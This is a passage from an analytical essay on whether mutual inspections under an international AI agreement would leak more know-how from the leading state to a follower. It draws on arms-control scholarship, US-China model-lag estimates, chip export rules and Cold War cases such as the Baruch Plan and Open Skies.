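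Iraq in the 1990s shows that fear of revealing targeting information can be enough to make a state resist inspections. United Nations inspectors wanted to confirm that Saddam Hussein's government had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. According to Coe and Vaynman, the government had suspended them by 1996 but kept obstructing visits, especially to Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something illegal to hide. Iraq did not lead the world in any of these technologies, and the inspectors' home countries had nothing to learn from its engineers, but the government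 still believed that it had more to lose from inspections than it could bear.

The realist's premise is only about know-how. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors also has to consider how vulnerable its buildings are, and there is no obvious reason why the state with the better models should have the more vulnerable buildings.

Whether a state has a lead, and how large it is, can itself be a secret. Harack and colleagues mention that inspectors might discover that a state is bluffing about its power. Britain similarly worried between the world wars that inspectors would see how few supplies it had. A leader whose advantage was smaller than others supposed would have reason to avoid inspections, but so would a follower that had exaggerated its progress.

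### AI's place in the wider economy

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman returned to the trade-off with Tristan Volpe and asked why it is worse for some technologies than for others. They start from the fact that almost every military technology also has civilian uses, and they rate each technology on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian drones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Nuclear technology has few but important uses, while ships and motor vehicles are used everywhere.

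Poor distinguishability means that an agreement needs more monitoring, since a factory with an innocent purpose could be making weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this makes the floor harder to reach. High integration lowers the ceiling because inspections reveal more. Other equipment relies on the same technology, so a weakness in one drone may also be a weakness in the rest of the fleet. A widely used technology is also located near many other things, which inspectors will see when they come to inspect it. In civilian industry, inspectors may learn trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe count this as an economic loss that can become a security risk if it makes the rival more powerful, which is close to the realist's fear about AI know-how.

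Vaynman and Volpe call technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated the "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies and counted 29 cases, because some technologies changed position over time. Five cases were in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Among these five, they found only one arms control agreement, the ban on biological weapons, which they consider flawed because it has serious verification problems.

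Nuclear technology shows how integration affects what an inspection exposes. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so it is hard to tell civilian from military use. States have still accepted intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe think this is because nuclear sites are separate from almost everything else, and a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's army. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but their concern was about nuclear technology, and they did not mention any risk to other parts of West German security.

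Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one, with any sign of its purpose hidden in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. AI is also becoming part of so many weapons and products that even a limited look could reveal something about many of them. They conclude that agreements to limit military AI face insurmountable problems and suggest that states would do better to agree on how they behave than on what they may possess.

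That forecast goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's evidence. Their study excluded technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, or that only improve the performance of other weapons. Their conclusion describes AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities, which makes it rather like the technologies they excluded. Harack and colleagues are also more hopeful about part of the problem. They think five years of serious effort could make rules for computations in data centres verifiable, while rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain verifiable only to a limited extent. Training a frontier model still takes a large, specialised building, and inspectors can find and count such buildings more easily than they can examine the software in a drone. Harack and colleagues' optimism depends on equipment that checks computations without revealing them to the other side,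 so it does not contradict the view that ordinary inspectors would see too much.

The more important limitation for the third premise is that Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies, not states. High integration makes inspections riskier for every state. It would make them riskier for the leader than for its rival only if the leader had also built AI more deeply into its industry and armed forces. That is often the case, but a country could have the best models in the world and still be slower than its rival to use AI in factories, ports and weapons. Inspectors visiting the rival would then see less advanced models connected to a greater number of important systems.

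Where a state puts its data centres also affects the risk. An American cloud company may train its own models in the same building where it stores the records of thousands of businesses, so inspectors would come close to secrets that belong to neither government. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. A follower still building most of its facilities could do this more cheaply than a leader that had already built its own.

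### Closed states and military sites

Coe and Vaynman's own account of who risks most from inspections gives reason to doubt the realist's premise that the leader has more to expose. They compare two imaginary states. One has a free press, and the inspected sites belong to civilian firms with no role in security. In the other, the government controls the press, and the armed forces own and run the sites. Inspectors in the open state would find few other secrets nearby, and newspapers would already have published much of what they saw. In the closed state, they might discover the strength of other military forces, the true condition of the economy, corruption in the government or divisions among the officers. The closed state therefore faces the more severe trade-off, whichever state has better technology.

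The nuclear agreement between Iran and the United States followed this pattern, according to Coe and Vaynman. It gave inspectors thorough access to civilian reactors and centrifuge plants, but it did not provide for monitoring the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the kind of explosives a nuclear bomb requires. Inspections there could have helped the United States choose targets for a future attack.

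On this test, China should have more to fear from equal inspections than the United States. American AI companies are private, journalists write about them constantly, and local authorities often publish the plans for their data centres. The Chinese government controls what people can report much more tightly. But the test fits the two countries only roughly. DeepSeek and Alibaba are companies too, so a visit to one of their data centres need not take inspectors through an army base, and some American developers supply their models to the US armed forces.

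The argument also has a gap, because a free press makes a country's politics and economy visible but doesn't make companies publish their training methods. An American AI developer can be as secretive as a government department, and it has a strong commercial reason to be. Coe and Vaynman's comparison therefore works well for the targeting information in the table above but poorly for the know-how.

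### What the rival already knows

Inspectors can leak only what the other side has not already found out. Harack and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a state would lose no security by admitting inspectors because intelligence agencies had already discovered everything beyond the rule itself that inspections might accidentally reveal. What matters is therefore marginal leakage, meaning what inspections would add to the rival's knowledge, rather than everything inspectors would see. In the previous section's worked example, the leader's loss (c) and the follower's gain (f) should likewise count only information that is new to the rival.

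A host has trouble estimating how much its rival already knows, so it might protect a secret that leaked years ago or expose one that it wrongly believed had leaked. The rival's previous knowledge reduces what an inspection reveals, but seldom to nothing, because confirmation also has some value. If the rival's analysts are 60% sure that a site holds 100,000 chips, an inspector's count gives their generals a figure they can plan around.

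If the leader is the United States, its openness favours it under equal inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect more open societies to be easier to monitor unilaterally, and the United States believed during the Cold War that its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union. If Chinese analysts can already learn the size, owner and power supply of most American data centres from public sources, they would learn little from an inspection that confirms these facts. American analysts probably know less about the equivalent Chinese sites, so they would learn more from the same inspection in China.

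For the models themselves, roughly the reverse is true. Many Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. American engineers can therefore run, examine and retrain these models. Most leading American models are closed, meaning that customers can use them over the internet but their developers keep the weights and design details secret. China would therefore learn more about American models from equal access to developers' premises than the United States would learn about Chinese ones.

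The contrast has limits. Developers that publish a model's weights do not usually publish the training data, the full training code or a record of failed experiments, and an inspector might learn something about all of these. Chinese companies can keep their best models to themselves, and Meta has published the weights of many American models. A government that expected inspections could also tell its companies to stop publishing weights beforehand, which would leave more for inspectors to discover.

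The United States would probably learn the most from inspections of state and military programmes. Neither government publishes much about its military AI, but American budgets, congressional hearings and newspapers reveal more than their Chinese counterparts do. The table illustrates these differences with invented numbers, in which each unit is a piece of information that inspectors would see.

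| Host and subject | Seen by inspectors | Already known to the rival | New to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, models | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| China, models | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| United States, state and military programmes | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| China, state and military programmes | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Which country exposes more depends on w, the value of one unit of information about state and military programmes relative to one unit about models. The United States gives away 7 + 2w and China gives away 2 + 5w, which are equal when w is 5/3, or about 1.7. Below that value the third premise is correct, and above it the follower has more to expose. With w at 1, the United States gives away 9 and China 7, a much smaller difference than the 7 against 2 for models alone.

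This result assumes that inspectors would have access to both company and military sites. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that they would not, because states resist inspection most at military sites. Washington and Beijing would find it easier to agree on visits to company data centres, just as Iran found it easier to open its reactors than its bases. Under such an agreement, the United States would lose most of what it stood to learn about Chinese military programmes, while China could still learn most of what it stood to learn about American models, at least if the inspectors could examine code. Both sides would also still wonder about secret training at military sites, so the floor might be out of reach.

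The third premise is therefore strongest for an agreement that sends inspectors into companies to examine how they train their models. It is much weaker for one under which inspectors only count chips, since the United States probably has less left to hide about its chips than China does. It might well be false for an agreement that covered military computing, although China would be unlikely to sign one.

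## Whether what leaks would help the follower catch up

The realist's fourth premise holds only if the follower can use what its inspectors learn to build better AI sooner than it would have alone. Seeing how a leading company trains its models is valuable, but it doesn't guarantee faster progress. If Chinese developers would have worked out an American training method themselves within six months, an inspection that reveals it saves them six months at most. The size of the existing gap therefore limits how much a leak can help.

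### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

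The test is lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If they had required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag would have been six months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It found that two Chinese open-weight models lagged by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, did about as well as American models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In an attack on a simulated company network, a 32-step job that AISI thinks would take a human expert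 about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had only a few such networks and treats this result as weaker evidence. Through most of 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months.

Neither study compares the United States with China directly, since American companies publish some weights and Chinese companies keep some secret. In the spring of 2026 this made little difference to Epoch's figure. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on the index, slightly above the 150.2 of a closed model from Alibaba, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. A bigger problem is that both studies cover only models that outsiders can test, while leading companies sometimes hold back their best work and governments may have programmes of their own. Developers of open-weight models also seem to tune them to public benchmarks.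 *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Direct comparisons of the two countries give longer lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. CAISI treats models like pupils sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

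p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12 times DeepSeek V4's.

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and kept some private, so its figure is harder to inflate by tuning a model to the tests. But CAISI belongs to one of the two rival governments, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index shows the gap holding steady, while CAISI finds it widening.

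More recent figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, and six to seven months behind in October on hacking. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) suggested that the lag could reach nine months.

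The gap can also look very different from one month to the next. In May, Dario Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but fell to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). When AISI and CAISI tested it together, it was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 attributes part of this variation to companies releasing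 models in jumps. The measured lag therefore depends on whether one compares the follower with the next model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through them all.

A lag of six to eight months is a reasonable estimate from this evidence. But that is the lag between finished models, and a country with fewer chips would have weaker models even if it knew everything its rival knew.

### Copies, methods and hints

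A leak can give the follower a copy of something, a method, or just the knowledge that something works.

Weights are the most valuable thing to copy, since they spare the follower both the research and the training. The copy goes out of date when the leader trains a better model. It may still help the follower build the next one, because AI companies now use their own models for research, and the follower could use the copy in the same way.

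A follower that learns which method worked can skip many of the experiments needed to find it. A record of failed experiments would save time in the same way. These savings matter because, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), spend far more on experiments than on the final training of their models. But the follower still has to train a new model with the method. Epoch assumes that this takes three months, during which the leader continues to advance.

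Knowing that something works saves a follower the least effort, though it can change what a company decides to attempt. People argued in the 1940s about whether the bomb's existence was itself the main atomic secret. Epoch compares this kind of knowledge to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first had done it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several other companies produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Companies usually announce their successes when they have a product to sell, so inspectors could reveal that something works early only if they saw unreleased work.

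### Why stolen secrets often disappoint

Kenneth Waltz, whose realism supplies the first premise, expected states to imitate the weapons of the most advanced power. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, disputes this, arguing that weapons have become so complex that imitation is much harder than it was a century ago. Before the First World War, Germany soon built battleships to match Britain's *Dreadnought* because its existing industries could supply most of what it needed. Despite extensive espionage, China has had far more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, especially with the engines. Gilli and Gilli explain that a modern fighter depends on laboratories, suppliers and experienced staff, which espionage can't provide, and that a country must already have much of this to use what it steals.

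Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, skill that people cannot fully put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that tried to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and the scientists who got a laser working had all spent time with, or at least talked to, people who had already built one. Training a frontier model probably involves similar skills, such as sensing early that a run is going wrong or guessing which small experiment's results will hold at a thousand times the size. An inspector learns much less of this in a two-day visit than an engineer does by working at the site for two years.

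Unlike a fighter engine, a model's weights and code can be copied perfectly. A country with the drawings of a turbine blade still has to cast the blade, but a copy of a program is already the finished product. A country that obtained a single file could therefore have the results of years of tacit skill without learning the skill itself. Training code transfers less completely than weights, because a company writes it for its own chips, network and data. Engineers using Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's would have to rewrite some of it.

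China also has much of what Gilli and Gilli think an imitator needs. DeepSeek has invented efficient methods of its own, which American engineers study, and its staff would need little more than a hint to understand what a rival had done. The fighter-engine comparison therefore applies poorly to Chinese software, though it applies rather well to Chinese chips. Most other countries would be much less able to use what their inspectors saw.

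### A catch-up calculation

Suppose the leader has five times the follower's compute and its training methods are six months ahead. If training efficiency triples each year, the six-month lead in methods multiplies the leader's effective compute by √3, or about 1.7. With both advantages, the leader can train as if it had 5 × √3, or about 8.7, times the follower's compute. If inspections revealed all of the leader's methods, the follower would still have only a fifth of the leader's compute.

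The natural way to compare these factors is on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step, because models tend to improve by similar amounts each time their compute doubles. For a compute lead of C, efficiency growth of g a year and a lag in methods of t years, the share of the gap that full disclosure closes is

t ln g / (t ln g + ln C).

With the numbers above, that is 0.55 / 2.16, or about a quarter.

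The result depends heavily on g, and published estimates of g differ widely. The figure of three comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. Across that interval, the share ranges from 16% to 34%. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimated roughly 16 to 60 times a year, using models from 2023 to 2025. Scher warned that his analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

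| Growth in efficiency a year | Value of six months' methods | Share of gap closed if compute lead is fivefold | Share of gap closed if compute lead is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 25% | 19% |
| 16 times | 4.0 times | 46% | 38% |
| 60 times | 7.7 times | 56% | 47% |

Ho and colleagues studied the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Scher's figures also cover later stages, which have become much more important since reasoning models appeared. They measure how quickly developers find ways to match an existing model with less computing power, which is what a follower is trying to do. But part of that reduction comes from training on the outputs of stronger models. A follower can do this from outside, so it should not count as a secret that inspectors might reveal. For methods that only an insider could see, the true figure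 is probably above three and well below 60, though nobody has measured it.

Six months may also be too long a lag in methods. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the efficiency of its methods grows threefold. Together they grow twelvefold a year, or about 4.3-fold in seven months. A follower seven months behind with a fifth of the compute would be getting more out of each chip than the leader, so its methods would not be behind. If efficiency grows 60-fold a year instead, the combined growth over seven months is about 24-fold. The follower's smaller supply of chips accounts for a factor of five, and the remaining factor of 4.9 equals just under five months of progress in methods. A follower can seem efficient because it has copied the leader's results, and outsiders know the compute lead only roughly. Still, it is hard to believe both that China is far behind in know-how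 and that it builds models seven months behind the best with a fifth of the chips.

The calculation also assumes that a method helps the follower as much as the leader. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then trained models of different sizes with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, and the switch to the transformer made up most of the gain they could explain. Most of the other innovations they tested showed little sign of depending on scale.

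A country short of compute might therefore get less from some of the leader's best methods. If methods that gave the leader a 1.7-fold gain gave the follower only a 1.4-fold gain, full disclosure would close about a sixth of the gap instead of a quarter. The effect should be modest for a fivefold difference in compute, since Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and extrapolations cover a far wider range. Other methods suit the side with less compute better. Epoch notes that companies with little compute have more reason to gamble on ways to save it, and a leader's engineers may have tried such a method without ever needing it.

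How much the follower gains also depends on how often inspectors come. If a single inspection revealed everything, the follower would gradually fall behind again as the leader kept inventing. If inspections every six months each revealed everything, the follower's methods would lag by zero to six months, or about three on average. An agreement meant to last for years would presumably need repeated inspections, so the realist is right to treat leakage as a continuing loss.

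### The chip controls of November 2026

In this calculation, a larger compute lead makes methods a smaller part of the gap, and the United States is trying to enlarge its lead. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. Anthropic said the export controls did not prevent this because they covered chip sales but not remote use.

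The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that regulators use. TechCrunch calculated that this is the maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Owners cannot avoid the limit by splitting a job between linked data centres. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned companies. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule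 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so any effect on Chinese models has yet to appear.

The same rule dropped an export control on model weights. That control was part of a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and The Vanguard USA. Its removal is weak evidence of how valuable Washington thinks weights are, but the government clearly put its effort into chips.

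If the rule works, it will affect the fourth premise in two opposite ways. With a tenfold compute lead, full disclosure of six months' methods would close 19% of the gap at the lower growth rate, so the leader would keep most of its advantage whatever inspectors saw. But the follower would want those methods more, because an American company that needs 1.7 times more computing power can buy more chips, while a Chinese company that cannot buy them can make up the difference only by using its chips more efficiently. Chinese inspectors would have more reason to look for training methods and less interest in anything else.

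### Who says that compute decides

Anthropic makes the strongest case for the importance of compute. It argues that algorithmic improvements multiply the value of compute but can't replace it, since finding them takes large numbers of experiments. It cites one study's estimate that the American compute advantage would be roughly 11 to 1 if Washington tightened export controls further, and another's projection that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. On this view, a few leaked methods would be of little help to a follower without the chips to use them.

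Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells access to closed models, and Chinese developers compete with it by offering cheaper ones that anyone can download. The same paper recommends that the US government restrict those developers' access to chips and punish them for copying American models. Chip sellers have the opposite interest. Executives who want larger budgets for data centres also have reason to say that compute decides everything.

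Epoch AI, which does not sell models, reaches a similar conclusion in more cautious terms. It notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and it doubts that copying innovations could make up for that difference. One reason is that large companies also read academic papers and their smaller rivals' reports, so a published trick helps everyone and leaves the ratio unchanged. Secrets from an inspection would be different if only the follower learned anything new, as the realist's fifth premise claims.

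Anthropic's paper also helps the realist with its claim that Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier by getting around chip controls and extracting American innovations from American models. Anthropic thinks the American lead could be 12 to 24 months if both routes were closed, compared with at least "several months" now. If extraction accounts for much of that difference, knowledge from the leader is very useful to a country with few chips.

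### What the follower can learn without inspectors

Companies publish some of their methods and reveal others through their products. Staff talk to friends at other companies, and some change jobs. Hiring probably favours the United States at present. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Even so, one experienced engineer who returned to China would take back more tacit knowledge than a team of inspectors could gather.

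Espionage can supply far more confidential files than an escorted inspector would have much chance of taking. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working for Chinese companies. A jury later convicted him.

A developer can distil a stronger model without an insider, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Epoch reports that DeepSeek's researchers used outputs from their own R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba. R1 answered 71.5% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters got 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion got 33.8%. About four billion tokens (fragments of words) of R1's output were enough to distil it, and Epoch thinks that MiniMax may have collected 100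 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it.

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek might have inappropriately distilled its models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US security agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. The accusers are commercial or political rivals of the accused, and outsiders cannot check the account records. But distillation is easy and common, so the dispute is mainly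 about how much of China's progress depends on it.

These channels reduce how much more the follower would learn from inspections. If a Chinese company can already train on the answers of an American model, it would learn nothing new from an inspector who watched that model answer questions. Competitors also usually learn that a method works when the product is released.

Inspection leaks could still help a follower that already uses distillation to copy how the leader's finished models behave. Epoch notes that distillation cannot by itself produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task. A developer also has to let its model practise by trial and error in simulated environments, which takes software and experience that never appear in the model's answers. The Decoder suggests that heavy use of distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly at hacking. Inspectors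 who saw how an American company builds those environments could pass that missing knowledge to its rivals, and a single detail can help a follower that has worked out everything else more than one that is starting from nothing.

The effort that developers put into distillation shows only to a limited extent that small leaks are valuable. They would not open thousands of accounts to collect something worthless, but they collect billions of tokens, which nobody would get from a tour of a data centre. How quickly companies reproduced reasoning models from limited public information is better evidence. It shows that skilled engineers can do a lot with a hint, but also that they often don't need an inspector to get one.

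What inspections leak could help the follower more if the leader gets better at keeping secrets. American companies are trying to block distillation, and they can keep their strongest models for selected customers. If they succeed, Chinese developers will learn less from outside, the lag in methods will grow, and each inspection could reveal more. With a lag of 18 months instead of six, and the same fivefold compute lead, the leader's better methods would be worth about a 5.2-fold increase in compute at the lower growth rate, and full disclosure would close half of the gap. The fourth premise is always true of weights, and moderately true of training methods while the follower is this close. The objection would be much stronger if the leader had stopped every other leak and was then asked to let inspectors read its code.

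## Earlier arms control cases in which equal access cost one side more

No government has inspected another's AI, so evidence on how leaders and followers react to inspection has to come from other technologies. The United States argued for decades with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, over what inspectors could see. Six negotiations are relevant to the realist's argument. The questions for each are who was ahead, what equal access would have revealed, who objected, and what settled the dispute.

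Governments' public positions can mislead about which inspections they would accept, so internal records are better evidence where they exist. According to Coe and Vaynman, American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that Washington would not have considered safe at home, because they were confident that Moscow would refuse and leave them with the moral high ground.

### The atomic monopoly, 1946

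In early 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international authority take over uranium supplies and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Once the plan was fully in effect, no country would own atomic weapons, so the United States would give up an advantage that no other country had.

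The report divides this advantage into knowledge and physical facilities. Theoretical knowledge can pass to a rival in a conversation or a formula, and it would help the rival rule out unworkable designs and work on several steps at once. Barnard and his colleagues could not estimate how much time this would save, but thought it might be a year or so, or nothing significant, depending on how much the rival already knew. Plants, stockpiles and practical experience would take far longer to transfer.

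The Acheson–Lilienthal report, officially titled *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), therefore proposed releasing the knowledge in stages. Its covering letter suggested at least four. Diplomats at the United Nations would first receive enough to understand the plan. A committee of scientists had already sorted American atomic secrets into those to release at once, those to release eventually, and those to keep unless there was effective international control. Everything the diplomats needed was already public, in the first class, or among about a third of the items in the second. The new authority would learn more as it took over each activity, starting with raw materials, and might not receive weapons research until much later. If the plan collapsed partway through, the plants and bombs would still be in the United States.

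The consultants had not wanted to discuss stages in detail, because doing so implied distrust of other countries, but senior officials who reviewed their draft insisted on it. One of them, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the United States gave up its monopoly in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. This was a relative-gains argument, decades before Waltz and Grieco wrote. Guidance for the Joint Chiefs' representatives at the UN, in State Department records, likewise ruled out disclosing any specialised technology until the United States had a satisfactory solution on controls.

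In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the UN. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) made all but the first disclosures conditional on ratification of the treaty. Baruch also admitted that the plan could bring a rival closer to a bomb. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build one, but once the basic information was widely known and the authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized a plant could have a bomb in 12 months or less.

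The Soviet Union, which was behind, also objected. The Baruch Plan's stages protected the United States by making the Soviet Union take risks first. Soviet officials would have to open their uranium deposits to a survey while the Americans kept their bombs until an unspecified later date. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before any system of control began, and called the proposed inspections incompatible with sovereignty. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

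Better terms might not have changed the outcome. In November 1946, Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, but the Wilson Center doubts that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped it.

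The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than four years after the war. During the talks, its scientists were using information that spies had taken from Los Alamos, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. A third of the second-class secrets would probably have added little to what they had. Staged disclosure satisfied most of the American officials who worried about losing the monopoly, but it gave the lagging state no reason to sign, and no government ever tried it.

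### Open Skies, 1955

Coe and Vaynman describe a 1951 CIA estimate of whether the United States or the Soviet Union would learn more if inspectors counted both countries' armed forces. The CIA concluded that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" on atomic research because its own intelligence on the subject was poor. The United States would gain more from things inspectors noticed in passing, such as economic conditions and how well soldiers maintained their equipment, because the Soviet Union was so closed. The CIA recommended keeping inspectors away from technical details, even though this would also reduce what the Americans learned.

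At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. These equal terms would have revealed more about the Soviet Union, because much of it was closed to foreigners, while Soviet officials could already buy detailed maps of the United States and read about its air bases in the newspapers. *Open Skies*, a history of the proposal, describes reducing the secrecy around Soviet military activities as one of the proposal's aims.

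Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, rejected the idea the same evening. Bohlen's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) records Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would merely let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that he must have wished for good aerial photographs of the enemy during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that this was true in wartime. The formal reply came in September, when the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent a long list of questions. Eisenhower, who was ill, answered in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* (1955) that he was encouraged and hoped they could agree, but they never did.

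The objection came from the trailing state, as the United States had at least ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union at the time. Secrecy was valuable to the Soviet Union because it was weak. American analysts were overestimating its bomber force, and photographs would have corrected them and shown American planners where to aim. According to Coe and Vaynman, a 1963 paper for the US arms control agency identified this as the main Soviet worry about inspectors. The second was that inspectors would be an authority on Soviet soil that the leadership didn't control.

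In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they threatened no Soviet military secrets, so it did not object to inspections on principle. That year it also proposed general disarmament in stages, with more inspection as each side had fewer weapons left to hide. Under this plan, disarmament would come before full control. The United States had wanted control first in 1946, and each government preferred the order in which the other took the larger early risk.

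Spying settled the matter. Within a year of the summit, American aircraft were photographing the Soviet Union without permission, and satellites followed in 1960.

### From the missile freeze to SALT I

Satellites also allowed the two powers to agree on limits without exposing anything new. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences on both sides, with extensive inspections to verify compliance. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, though at one point it proposed some of its own, at declared missile sites and factories. It had another reason to refuse, because it had fewer weapons and a freeze would have kept it behind.

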